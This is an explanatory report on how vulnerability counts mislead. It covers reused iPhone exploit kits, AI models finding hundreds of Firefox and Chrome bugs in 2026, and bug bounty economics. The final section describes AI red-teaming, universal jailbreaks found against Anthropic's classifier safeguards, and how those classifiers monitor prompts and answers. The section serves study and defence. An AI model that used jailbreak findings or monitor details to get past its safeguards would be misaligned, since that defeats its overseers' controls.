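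But the ranges follow each other without a gap, up to iOS 17.2.1 in December 2023. If the developers had each exploit before Apple fixed the flaw, their customers could get into Safari on a fully updated phone for more than four years. Google doesn't say whether they had all five that early, and some of the exploits may have been added to target people with old software.

Exploits last much longer on phones that nobody updates. Google followed Coruna through three groups of users in 2025:

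1. In February it captured parts of the kit from a customer of a surveillance company.
2. In the summer a suspected Russian espionage group was using it on hacked Ukrainian websites.
3. At the end of the year criminals operating from China were using it on a large number of fake financial websites to steal cryptocurrency.

Apple had fixed the newest of Coruna's browser flaws in January 2024, nearly two years before the criminals used it. Google Threat Intelligence Group doesn't know how the kit changed hands, but suspects an active market in "second hand" exploits.

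DarkSword spread even faster. Schneier on Security's *DarkSword Malware* (2026) describes it as probably designed by a government. Researchers disclosed it in March 2026, and a newer version was publicly available on GitHub within a week, according to Help Net Security's *An Instagram ad was all it took* (2026). One victim's phone was infected when an advertisement loaded as they scrolled through Instagram. In October the security company Censys found five servers still distributing DarkSword, Welingelichte Kringen reports. The operators were renting it to other criminals and had 75 customer accounts.

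Hardening raises the cost of building an exploit chain but does little to raise the cost of reusing it, so even an expensive chain can cost little per victim. If a chain costs $5 million and a government uses it on 50 people, the government pays $100,000 per victim. If criminals later use the same chain on 50,000 people, the original cost comes to $100 per victim, and the criminals may have paid almost none of it.

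Nobody knows how many people these kits have infected. The phone-security company iVerify found 1.07 spyware infections per 1,000 consumer devices it monitored, and attributed three-quarters of its detections to criminals seeking passwords or cryptocurrency. Help Net Security reports that none of the DarkSword or Coruna infections found at companies involved anyone above managing director. iVerify's rate can't be applied to all iPhone owners, because people who install a spyware scanner aren't typical. The company also profits from concern about spyware.

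Apple wrote in 2025 that there had "never been a successful, widespread malware attack against iPhone". It said the only system-level attacks it saw came from mercenary spyware, which costs millions of dollars and targets very few people. Six months later, iVerify (2026) called DarkSword the second mass attack on iOS disclosed in two weeks, and estimated that up to 270 million devices were running vulnerable versions. AppleInsider credits Apple's fast fixes with limiting the damage, but says Google's findings cast doubt on the idea that advanced exploits stay rare because they are hard to build.

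The two sides are partly talking about phones with different software. Apple's fixes stopped both kits on updated phones, which supports its case for hardening and quick patching. But Apple's description of the victims as few and carefully chosen no longer fits people with older software, because thieves can now attack them with tools that governments once paid for.

### Why a yearly count misleads

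*Apple patches CoreGraphics zero-day used in 'extremely sophisticated' targeted attacks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes CVE-2026-86950 as the second such zero-day Apple had patched that year. Despite that low count, Apple sent spyware warnings to users in 110 countries in August, according to Infostart's *Veszélyre figyelmeztet az Apple* (2026), and in 99 countries from late October.

The count includes only attacks that somebody noticed, and spyware developers work hard to go unnoticed. Restarting a phone can erase the traces of DarkSword, and two of the spyware programs that Google found with it delete crash reports. Better detection raises the count. In 2022 Apple gave $10 million to fund groups that investigate spyware, and the iPhone's record will look worse if they find more attacks as a result.

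The records also omit some flaws and put others in the wrong year. Eleven of Coruna's 23 exploits have no CVE number in Google's list, although Google says its matching of exploits to CVEs may change. CVE-2026-20700 counts towards 2026 because Apple fixed it that February, but attackers were using it in November 2025.

Successful hardening can even increase the public count of flaws by making attackers use more of them per attack. Suppose spyware companies build ten exploit chains a year with two flaws each, and investigators uncover 20% of the chains. The public count is then four flaws. After years of hardening, the companies build only four chains a year, but each needs six flaws, and investigators now uncover half of the chains. The count triples to 12, although the companies build 60% fewer chains.

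A fairer test would compare infection rates on iPhones with and without MIE, over the same months and on the same iOS version. A company that scans large numbers of phones could attempt this. It would need to account for who owns the phones, because people at high risk may be the first to buy the protected models. Apple plans to give 1,000 iPhone 17s to groups that support such people.

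## AI searches of heavily tested software in 2026

In 2026 Mozilla and Google used AI models to search the code of their browsers, Firefox and Chrome, and the number of security bugs they fixed rose more than tenfold. Mozilla fixed 423 in Firefox in April, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Google fixed 1,072 in two versions of Chrome. People had been fuzzing and auditing both browsers for years, and earning bounties for what they found. This makes 2026 a natural experiment, because the search method changed while the code stayed much the same. The results show how many flaws a long testing programme can leave behind, but not how many it removed, because nobody ran the same search on a browser that had skipped the testing.

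### Firefox from February to April

The first round, in February, used Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* describes how Anthropic's staff found more than a dozen security bugs, starting in the JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages. They then searched the rest of the browser with Mozilla. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, the model scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files and produced 112 unique reports. Of these, 22 were security bugs, 14 of them high-severity, and Mozilla fixed them in Firefox 148. Some of the other 90 were bugs that fuzzers usually find, but the model also found types of logic error that fuzzers had missed.

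Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by Claude Mythos Preview, the model that also found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. That is more than the 258 Mozilla fixed in all of 2025, according to Security.NL's *Mozilla dichtte mede dankzij AI vorige maand ruim vierhonderd Firefox-lekken*. The twelvefold increase over Opus 4.6 can't be attributed to the model alone, because Mozilla had built its own search system in the meantime.

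Mozilla breaks down the 423 fixes in April as follows. Three of the figures are approximate because Mozilla split 111 of the bugs it found internally into rough thirds instead of giving exact counts.

| How the bug came to light | Bugs fixed in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| Other AI models in the same system | About 37 |
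| Mozilla's other methods, such as fuzzing | About 37 |
| Reports from outsiders | 41 |

AI models in Mozilla's system account for about 345 of the 423, or 82%. The other 78 or so are still more than three times the monthly average for 2025. Outside reports to Mozilla had risen significantly over the previous few months, and some of the people who sent them were probably using AI models too.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high, 80 moderate and 11 low. Ordinary use of the browser, such as visiting a web page, can trigger a high-rated bug. A moderate bug would be rated high if it didn't require the victim to do something unusual and complicated, and a low one is an annoyance such as a harmless crash. None was rated critical, but Mozilla reserves that label for bugs that are already public or that attackers are known to be using, and otherwise makes no technical distinction between critical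 and high.

### A test case for every bug

Mozilla had tried language models before. It asked GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to read risky code and point out vulnerabilities, but too many of the reports were wrong. A false report takes seconds to generate and much longer for an engineer to dismiss. The system Mozilla built in 2026 avoids most of this cost by making the model demonstrate each bug:

1. Mozilla chooses a file or function, using human judgment and automated signals, and starts a temporary virtual machine to search it.
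2. A prompt tells the model that this part of the code contains a bug and asks it to find the bug and build a test case.
3. The model forms a hypothesis, writes a test case such as a web page, and runs it in a version of Firefox with sanitizers, the error checks that fuzzers also rely on. Techzine reports that Mozilla treats a crash in this version as strong evidence of a memory error.
4. A second model reviews the first one's result, to weed out mistakes before a person looks at it.
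5. Mozilla removes duplicates, rates the bug and passes it to an engineer to fix.

Firefox displays each website in a restricted process, and a more privileged parent process controls the browser. When searching for sandbox escapes, the model may rewrite the Firefox code that runs in the restricted process, to imitate an attacker who has already taken it over. The model must then break into the parent process without changing that process's code. Mozilla says fuzzers rarely find sandbox escapes and that the AI search covers this part of the browser much more thoroughly.

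More than 100 people contributed code to the bug fixes and the search system, and Mozilla describes "long days" over several months.

### What years of fuzzing had missed

Mozilla published a dozen of the bug reports early, choosing them to cover different parts of the browser. One concerns tables in web pages. A page can make a table cell extend over all the remaining rows, and Firefox stored the number of rows in a field that couldn't hold a value above 65,535. The model's very short test case adds more rows than that. Fuzzers had missed the bug for years, probably because a random input almost never combines that setting with such a long table.

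A 20-year-old bug was in Firefox's code for XSLT, a language for transforming documents. A lookup function could end up calling itself before it had finished. The second call could make Firefox move its table of stored entries and free the old memory while the first call was still using it. Another bug, in the code for labelling a group of form fields, was 15 years old. Triggering it required a precise combination of edge cases in distant parts of the browser, including the limit on how deeply functions can call each other and the routine that frees unused memory.

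The logs also contain evidence that earlier security work had succeeded. In previous years, researchers had escaped the sandbox several times by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects take their default behaviour. Mozilla changed the design so that, by default, prototypes in the parent process can't be altered, rather than fixing each case separately. The models in 2026 tried this route many times and failed, but these blocked attempts don't appear in any count of fixed bugs.

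### Chrome's 1,072 fixes

Google had used language models to improve its fuzzing since 2023. In early 2026 it built a system that uses its Gemini model to search the whole Chrome code base for vulnerabilities. The system's early finds included a sandbox escape that had gone undetected for more than 13 years and could have let an attacker read files on the user's computer. Google scans the same code repeatedly, because a model's results vary from run to run and newer models may find more.

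Chrome 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. These two versions averaged 536 fixes each, compared with fewer than 47 for the earlier ones. Unlike Mozilla, Google doesn't break the total down by who or what found the bugs. By March, outsiders had sent Google more reports in 2026 than in all of 2025, and Google changed its bounty rules in response. AI also sped up the fixing by drafting candidate fixes for most vulnerabilities, so part of the rise may come from clearing bugs that would previously have waited longer.

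Google also scans new code changes every 24 hours. In May, these scans stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users, including one that Google called critical. The much larger figure of 1,072 includes a backlog that built up over many years. When Google first switched on ClusterFuzz, a similar backlog lowered the share it caught before release. The daily scans probably matter more in the long run, since Google says that bulk scans of the whole code base can't keep up with developers' changes.

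Catching a bug before release also avoids the risk that attackers will work out the flaw from its fix before users are protected, which is the harm that worried Rescorla. Chrome's source code is public, and a fix typically appears there weeks before most users receive it. With hundreds of fixes per version, attackers have many more to study. Google now moves serious fixes straight into the version people are using and is testing two security releases a week.

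Fuzzing remains useful alongside AI models. Google says fuzzing is especially good at finding bugs caused by interactions between distant parts of the code or by a combination of apparently unrelated operations. AI models can find such bugs too, as one did with Mozilla's 15-year-old bug, but the two methods find different bugs often enough that Mozilla and Google still use both.

### Old flaws and better searching

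In Chromium's *Quarterly Updates* (2026), the Chrome team attributes the growing number of bugs to AI models' skill at finding them. Google says the numbers don't reflect a decline in Chrome's security, according to Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026). This explanation is probably right, but Google has an interest in it. Mozilla's fixes rose from 60 or 70 in March to 423 in April, and developers could hardly have added that many new flaws in a month. The 13-, 15- and 20-year-old bugs also support the explanation, although the companies picked them as examples and haven't published the ages of the rest.

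If the flaws were already there, earlier testing missed a large number of them. At its 2025 pace, Mozilla would have needed about 16 months to fix as many bugs as its AI system contributed in April. The diminishing returns from adding fuzzing machines don't apply here because the models read the code and reason about it, so they could easily find some flaws that fuzzers almost never hit.

The results of one search can be a poor guide to what the next will find. Opus 4.6 found 22 security bugs in nearly 6,000 Mozilla files, and Mythos Preview found 271 more within about two months. If Mozilla had stopped after the first search, it might have concluded that few bugs remained.

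Figures for other software are harder to interpret. In September, Apple fixed more than 120 flaws in iOS 27 and iPadOS 27 (Mendes, 2026, *Here’s every security fix included in iOS 27 and iPadOS 27*). Six weeks later, it fixed another 286 in iOS 27.2 and macOS 27.2 (Kovacs, 2026, *iOS, macOS 27.2 Patch 286 Bugs*). AI may well have found some of these flaws, since The Next Web lists Apple among the 12 named organisations with early access to Mythos Preview. But neither total separates flaws found by AI from the rest, and the second total also includes macOS.

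Some of the growth in the CVE catalogue comes from record-keeping. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports a forecast for the year by FIRST, an association of security response teams, and attributes most of the unexpected rise to AI tools. It adds that two organisations that issue entries had expanded their work and filled in old records. The browser figures are better evidence of AI's effect because Mozilla and Google counted fixes to their own code.

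### How useful the bugs would be to an attacker

Most of these bugs wouldn't be enough for an attack on their own. An attacker who takes over Firefox's JavaScript engine, for example, controls only the restricted process for one website, and still needs a sandbox escape and usually a way past the operating system's own defences. Mozilla's sandbox reports are based on the assumption that the attacker has already taken over the restricted process.

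An attacker who needs one bug to take over a browser's restricted process and another to escape its sandbox is limited by whichever kind is scarcer. Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* counts 13 sandbox escapes among the 167 vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 159 in October. If 50 of the other 154 let an attacker take over the restricted process, there would be 650 possible pairs. Fixing 25 of the 50 would leave 325 pairs, and fixing only six or seven of the escapes would leave about as many. Fixing all 13 escapes would leave none. A total count is therefore a poor measure of how difficult an attack is unless it is broken down by type of bug.

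Help Net Security reports that only a small share of the CVEs in 2026 need fast action, because attackers are using them or probably soon will, and that this share has held steady. It also says the work of patching these CVEs has stayed flat. These two claims can't both be quite right, since a steady share of a growing total means more urgent flaws. Under either claim, the number of dangerous flaws seems to have grown much less than the 1,072 fixes in Chrome might suggest.

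However, the vulnerabilities AI finds don't seem to be mostly trivial. A Google analysis found that they are more likely than other vulnerabilities to let an attacker run code remotely, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google*. AI can also make vulnerabilities easier to exploit. Calif's staff, working with Mythos Preview, took six days to turn two bugs into full control of a protected Mac. In November OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Cyber model had reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and built 948 working exploits that give an attacker higher privileges, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). The kernel figures are OpenAI's own, and an attacker would first need a way onto the machine. But if models can build exploits in such numbers, the difficulty of writing one protects users less than it used to.

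### Whether Firefox can run out of flaws

Mozilla drew a bold conclusion from the first 271 bugs. In Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, it wrote that Firefox has a limited number of defects and that it is now becoming possible to find every one. The argument has three steps:

1. Attackers have had an advantage because skilled people can find bugs that automated tools can't. An attacker can spend months looking for one such bug, while the maker has to protect the entire browser.
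2. Mozilla has found no type or complexity of bug that people can find and Mythos Preview can't. If machines can find all of them cheaply, the attacker's advantage shrinks.
3. The model hasn't found anything that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Mozilla doesn't expect future models to reveal entirely new kinds of flaw, because people designed Firefox in separate parts so that they could understand it.

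The second step is weaker than it looks, because a model that can find every type of bug may still miss many bugs of each type. The third relies on the bugs that models have found so far, which wouldn't include any that only a better model could find. Mozilla also acknowledges that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand. Any single version of Firefox has a finite number of flaws, but Mozilla now releases a new version every two weeks. Two weeks after the announcement, its engineers wrote that they hadn't yet found all of Firefox's latent bugs.

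If Mozilla were close to finding all the vulnerabilities in Firefox, the number of fixes should have fallen sharply since April. We can't tell from CVE entries whether it did, because Mozilla changed how it counts bugs. It used to group memory-safety bugs its own staff found into shared entries, and three entries for Firefox 150 covered 316 bugs. By the autumn it was publishing a separate entry for each bug, as Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*.

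| Version | Release in 2026 | CVE entries | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 150 | April | 41 | About 354 |
| Firefox 152 | 16 June | 42 | – |
| Firefox 153 | 21 July | 63 | – |
| Firefox 159 | 27 October | 167 | 167 |
| Firefox 160 | 10 November | More than 100 | More than 100 |
| Firefox 161 | 24 November | 110 | 110 |

The June figure comes from Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026061653* (2026), the July figure from Mozilla's security advisory (2026), and the two November figures from Mynavi News' *「Firefox 160」を試す* (2026) and *「Firefox 161」を試す* (2026). The figure of 354 is based on the assumption that each of Firefox 150's 38 other entries covers one bug. Between April and October, CVE entries per version quadrupled while the number of bugs fixed fell by about half.

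Versions also came out more often in the autumn, so fixes per month are a fairer comparison. The last three versions and a smaller update, for which CERT-FR's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans Mozilla Firefox* (2026) lists two fixes, contain at least 379 fixes over six weeks. That is roughly 270 a month, about a third below April but still more than 12 times the rate in 2025. The share of bugs rated high severity was almost the same, at 65% in Firefox 159 compared with 66% of the 271 in April. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) lists 108 high, 52 moderate and 7 low for Firefox 159.

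The number of bugs remaining can be roughly estimated by assuming that search effort stayed constant, nobody added new flaws and all the bugs were equally easy to find. Under those assumptions, a fall from 423 to 270 bugs a month over about six and a half months would mean that Mozilla was removing roughly 7% of the remaining bugs each month and had about 4,000 left. The number that current models can find is probably lower, because new flaws and increased searching both kept the later count up. But the estimate leaves out any bugs that only a better model could find.

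The monthly count may also reflect how quickly Mozilla's engineers can fix bugs. If the models find bugs faster than the engineers can fix them, the count will stay level until the backlog is cleared, however many flaws remain.

Outsiders' reports provide a separate check on whether bugs were getting harder to find. Firefox 153 had 60 individual entries, mostly from outsiders because Mozilla still grouped most of its own finds then. Excluding three from OpenAI leaves 57 over five weeks, or about 11 a week. For Firefox 159, Tamindir counts 102 bugs from Mozilla, 41 from OpenAI and 24 from independent researchers. Those 24 came over two weeks, or 12 a week, about the same rate as in July. After months of heavy fixing, new bugs were not yet noticeably harder for independent researchers to find, unless their tools had also improved.

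OpenAI's 41 bugs were all high-severity, and 34 came from Codex Security, its AI agent for finding vulnerabilities. Mozilla had been searching Firefox with its own models since February but had not reported these bugs. In November OpenAI said GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities, possibly including some of the 41. As in Anderson's example of a second tester, a different searcher still found many bugs. The searchers also had different strengths. Mozilla reported 12 of the 13 sandbox escapes in Firefox 159, and OpenAI reported none.

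The figures so far don't support the claim that Mozilla is about to find every flaw, though they don't rule it out for old code. The ages of the bugs would be a better test. If most of those in Firefox 159 entered the code after April, Mozilla may have nearly finished finding the older ones, and scanning each change before release could keep the total low. If most are years old, the models are still working through the older bugs. Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, so outsiders will have to wait to date the bugs from the autumn.

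## Bug bounties for Chrome and Firefox

Outsiders reported 41 of the 423 bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox in April 2026, about a tenth. In the early 2010s, people who earned bug bounties reported roughly a quarter of the vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox and Chrome. The bounties cost about $3,000 per vulnerability for Firefox and $1,200 for Chrome, which was cheap compared with hiring staff. But an outside report is worth paying for only if the company's own testers would have missed the flaw or found it too late. In 2026 Google and Mozilla began using AI tools to find many of the same flaws themselves, and both changed what they pay for.

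### What the early programmes paid

Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, examined three years of both programmes.

| Measure | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Total paid | About $580,000 | About $570,000 |
| Bounties paid | 501 | 190 |
| Average bounty | $1,158 | $3,000 |
| Share of fixed vulnerabilities that came from the programme | 28% | 24% |

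The researchers compared the cost of each programme with that of employing a developer on a browser security team, which they estimated at about $500 a day including overheads. SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts* gives their figures for the programmes as $485 a day for Chrome and $658 for Firefox, so each cost about as much as one employee.

Over three years, Google paid about $400,000 in bounties for 371 flaws in stable releases of Chrome, or $1,080 each. Its most prolific internal researcher found 263 vulnerabilities. If that researcher spent the same three years on this work at $150,000 a year, each one cost about $1,700, somewhat more than a bounty. A typical employee presumably found far fewer, which would make the difference much larger.

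The comparison leaves out the time staff spend checking outsiders' reports and fixing the bugs. It also leaves out the time hunters spend on searches that fail, which browser makers don't pay for, so part of the saving comes from unpaid work. Finifter and colleagues found that most recipients had earned only one reward and that bounty hunting didn't usually pay as well as a full-time job.

Mozilla paid a flat $3,000 for each qualifying flaw. Google graded its rewards, typically paying $500 or $1,000 but as much as $10,000 for a serious flaw. Google received 2.6 times as many vulnerabilities as Mozilla for almost the same total payout. The chance of a large reward can attract people even when most payments are small. But the two browsers differed in their code, users and rules, so the reward structure may explain only part of the difference. The count also doesn't reflect severity, and Firefox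 had far more critical vulnerabilities than Chrome, which Finifter and colleagues attributed to Chrome's architecture. Mozilla later switched to graded rewards, and its *Client Bug Bounty Program* now offers up to $20,000.

Most of these payments were for flaws that had already reached users. A bounty reduces undiscovered flaws but increases the number of vulnerabilities found after release, so a maker that starts a generous programme will look worse in the public counts for a while.

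### What outsiders find

*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) compares internal and external reports over a longer period. It covers 25,358 security reports for Chromium from 2008 to 2022 and 6,066 for Firefox from 2012 to 2022. Outsiders sent 48% of the Chromium reports and 30% of the Firefox reports.

In Chromium, insiders most often reported out-of-bounds memory accesses, while outsiders most often reported use-after-free errors. In Firefox, both groups mostly reported out-of-bounds accesses, insiders most often in the compiler that speeds up JavaScript and outsiders in the code that represents web pages. Outsiders sent more of the reports rated critical.

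These differences suggest that bounties add to internal testing, but they don't show that insiders would have missed any particular flaw, or that outsiders find the flaws that attackers exploit. Atefi and colleagues identified only 37 exploited vulnerabilities in Chromium and 18 in Firefox. Those in Firefox were most often in XPConnect, which links JavaScript to the browser's internal code. Outsiders rarely reported flaws there, but with only 18 cases, that could be chance.

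They also measured how often people reported a flaw that someone else had already reported. This gives some evidence on whether testing before release removes the easy flaws. The last row of the table shows the share of flaws rediscovered divided by the average time to a fix, because nobody can rediscover a flaw once it is fixed.

| Measure | Chromium, stable | Chromium, development | Firefox, stable | Firefox, development |
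|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders who reported flaws | 1,297 | 198 | 413 | 285 |
| Flaws found again | 8.6% | 4.3% | 9.3% | 12.4% |
| Average days to a fix | 81 | 12 | 74 | 103 |
| Found again per 10 days | 1.1% | 3.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

People rediscovered flaws about three times as fast in Chromium's development versions as in its stable ones, although less than a sixth as many outsiders reported flaws in the development versions. We would expect this if testers catch the easy flaws during development and leave the hard ones. The evidence from Firefox is weaker. People rediscovered flaws at nearly the same rate in both kinds of version, even though more outsiders were reporting flaws in the stable ones. Atefi and colleagues also conclude that flaws are harder to find in stable releases. The calculation is crude, because a few very slow fixes can distort the averages and the number of reporters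 omits everyone who searched and found nothing.

### Why a bounty needs many hunters

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public bounties on HackerOne, a platform that runs them for other organisations. In their model, each find makes a hunter less likely to find another bug in the same programme, while the rewards may grow. The hunter's incentive to continue is

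expected payoff at the kth bug = chance of finding a kth bug × total reward for k bugs

In the data, the chance fell in proportion to k to the power of −1.85, and the total reward grew as k to the power of 1.40. By the tenth bug, the chance was about 1/71 of its starting value and the total reward about 25 times higher, so the payoff had fallen to roughly a third of its starting value. Across all programmes, the chance fell much more slowly and the payoff had risen by about half by the tenth bug, so a hunter does better by moving to a new programme than by continuing with an old one.

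The number of bugs found depends mainly on how many people take part. Maillart and colleagues found that bugs grew as the number of hunters to the power of 1.10, so a programme with twice as many hunters found about 2.1 times as many bugs. Doubling the number of machines used for fuzzing, by contrast, finds only a few more. To explain their result, Maillart and colleagues draw on a theory by Brady, Anderson and Ball, in which each tester's skills and habits lead them to exercise the software differently. Hunters struggle to find more bugs once they have found those their own approach exposes, but a newcomer with another approach can find flaws that everyone else missed. Maillart and colleagues therefore advise companies to focus on recruiting new hunters rather than keeping successful ones.

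The figure of 1.10 probably overstates what recruitment achieves, because programmes with more bugs or better rewards attract more hunters. The relationship also can't hold indefinitely, because any version of a program has a finite number of flaws. Each new programme launched in a given month was associated with one or two fewer reports to each existing programme. A programme's rate of finds typically fell to about 40% of its earlier level each time its age increased tenfold. That decline is a poor guide to how many flaws remain, since hunters leave for easier targets before they run out of bugs.

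### How often two people find the same flaw

Outsiders would add little to a maker's own testing if everyone kept finding the same flaws. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used more than 2,600 vulnerabilities to estimate how often two different parties reported the same flaw. The paper's first version gave rates about three percentage points higher for Chrome and Firefox. For Chrome, it had relied on labels in Google's database that marked repeat reports by the same person, and some of ClusterFuzz's automatic reports, as duplicates.

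*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study by Ablon and Bogart for the research organisation RAND, instead examined zero-days that their finders had kept secret. CyberScoop reports the study's estimates of how many of these zero-days someone else also discovered over different periods.

| Study | Vulnerabilities | Found again |
|---|---|---|
| Herr and colleagues | All | 12.7% |
| Herr and colleagues | Chrome, 2009 to 2017 | 10.8% |
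| Herr and colleagues | Firefox | 14% |
| Herr and colleagues | Android, 2016 to 2017 | 21.9% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Secret zero-days, within 90 days | 0.87% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Secret zero-days, within a year | 5.7% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Secret zero-days, within 14 years | 40% |

The gap is larger than the difference between the headline figures of 12.7% and 5.7%. More than 60% of Chrome's rediscoveries came within a month of the first report, so at least 6.5% of its flaws were rediscovered in that month. That is over seven times the RAND figure for three months.

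Several differences between the studies help to explain this:

- RAND counted a rediscovery only if it became public. Ablon defines a collision as a flaw that somebody independently discovers and discloses, which leaves out any government or spyware company that found the flaw and also kept quiet. The think tank BASIC considered 5.7% too low because the study didn't account for other important parties working on the same software.
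- People keep a zero-day secret because they expect it to stay useful, so RAND's sample probably contains flaws that are harder to find than the average bounty report.
- Bounty hunters often search the same software at the same time with similar tools. Herr and colleagues give the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that nobody reported for three years until two teams found it within days of each other.

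Fixes, by contrast, lower the bounty figures. A maker usually fixes a reported flaw within weeks or months, after which nobody can find it again, while a secret flaw can remain open for years.

A low overlap usually means that many flaws remain, as in the earlier example of two teams searching the same code. But these rates can't be used directly in that calculation, because fixes keep the measured overlap low and make the number of remaining flaws look larger than it is, while flaws that everyone finds easily make it look smaller. Atefi and colleagues found that the chance of a second report in the browsers fell steeply in the first few days and then levelled off. They took this as a sign of a small pool of easy flaws alongside others that may stay hidden for a long time. The secret zero-days show a similar spread. About a quarter survived for less than 18 months and another quarter for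 a decade or more, according to The Intercept (2017).

The estimates also bear on Rescorla's argument against publishing flaws, which depends on the chance p that somebody malicious rediscovers them. If p is 12.7%, his formula implies that publication reduces total damage only if secret exploitation does at least 6.9 times as much damage as the attacks that follow an announcement. At 40%, the long-run RAND figure, the required ratio falls to 1.5. Neither rate measures malicious rediscovery directly, but both are well above the near-zero p that he thought possible. Browsers also update themselves, which reduces the damage from publication and makes the required ratio easier to reach.

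A high overlap in what searchers find is harder to interpret, because the searchers may be running out of flaws or all looking in the same places. In March 2026, Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* reported a recent increase in duplicate reports. Firefox can't have been nearly free of flaws, because Mozilla fixed hundreds of bugs the next month. More likely, people using similar tools, including AI models, were finding the same flaws. That would also weaken the case for recruiting more hunters, because two people who run the same model on the same code don't contribute different approaches.

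### Paying for what internal tools miss

After the surge of reports in early 2026, Google changed its Chrome bounty to favour reports that add to what it finds internally. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*, the base reward for a memory-safety flaw fell to $500, though Google pays more if an attacker could easily reach or exploit the flaw. Some rewards fell to a tenth of their previous value. Google kept the $250,000 maximum for a full exploit chain and offers a bonus of about the same size for defeating MiraclePtr.

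The cut makes sense if Google's tools would soon have found most of the simpler flaws anyway. Suppose they would have found nine out of ten. At $5,000 per report, Google pays $50,000 for each flaw it would otherwise have missed. At $500, it pays $5,000. But a lower reward also discourages the people who would have found the flaws that the tools miss, and a software maker can't easily tell in advance who those people are.

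Google reversed part of the cut within months. *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that it quadrupled the base rewards for memory-safety flaws on 13 October. If the base was still $500, it is now $2,000. The new terms focus on complex memory-safety vulnerabilities, which fits the aim of paying for flaws that automated searches miss.

Mozilla made a similar change through its timing rules. It used to encourage people to fuzz its test versions, and it split a bounty among everyone who reported the same flaw within 72 hours. Since March 2026, its own automated tools have had seven days to find a flaw before an outsider can claim a reward for it, because some researchers had been racing those tools. It also limited its highest reward to attacks that take over the browser's parent process.

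Total bounty spending can grow even when rewards per flaw fall. Google paid 747 researchers a record $17.1 million across all its bounty programs in 2025, over 40% more than the year before, according to TechRadar, and it expected to pay more in 2026.

Firefox is a better guide to how much outsiders still contribute, because there is no breakdown of Chrome's recent fixes. Outsiders' share of Firefox fixes rose from a tenth in April to 39% in Firefox 159 in October, but OpenAI accounted for most of the October reports, and independent researchers found 14%.

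### When most reports are wrong

Some bounties mostly receive reports of flaws that don't exist. The download tool cURL closed its bounty in January 2026, after receiving seven AI-generated reports within 16 hours. On 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities under its bounty for open-source software until at least early 2027. Google said automated submissions had risen significantly and the vast majority were not valid, according to ITPro's *Google pauses open source bug bounty scheme over AI slop submissions* (2026). The Internet Bug Bounty also paused new reports because of a surge in AI-assisted research. Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program* reports that Intel suspended a bounty that had paid up to $100,000 per flaw, though Intel hasn't confirmed that AI reports were the reason.

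Google says that assessing a Chrome report used to take five to 30 minutes, and sometimes longer. If each report takes 20 minutes and only one in 20 is valid, staff spend nearly seven hours for every real flaw, which can cost more than a $500 reward. Google and Mozilla now ask for a test case that reproduces the flaw, so the sender does more of the checking. Google has also automated much of its own, but small open-source projects may be unable to afford such automation.

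Closing a bounty reduces this workload, but it also gives outsiders less reason to look for vulnerabilities and report them to the maker. Attackers have no reason to stop looking. According to SecurityWeek's account of the 2013 study, underground buyers already paid far more than the browser bounties did.

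## AI models tested before release and attacked after it

Companies that build AI models also pay outsiders to find weaknesses, partly through HackerOne, the platform behind the bounties that Maillart and colleagues studied. In AI red-teaming, testers try to make a model do things its developer means to prevent, such as giving instructions for a chemical weapon. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that succeeds, and a universal jailbreak works across a class of forbidden requests. In the best-documented case, Anthropic's invited testers spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The company then opened a version of the system to the public, and somebody found one within a week. Its later safeguards have done better, but outside experts broke one of them after more than half a million attempts in a bounty had failed.

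Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, explain why Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which reliably get detailed answers to most harmful questions. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't tell whether the AI's answer to each one is correct. In their simplified model, an attacker without a universal jailbreak has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the attacker gets detailed answers to all of ten steps only 0.6% of the time.

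### Two months of invited testers and a week of the public

Constitutional Classifiers are separate AI models that monitor conversations with Claude, Anthropic's main model. One checks the user's prompt, and the other rates Claude's answer as Claude writes it and can stop it partway. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples it generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

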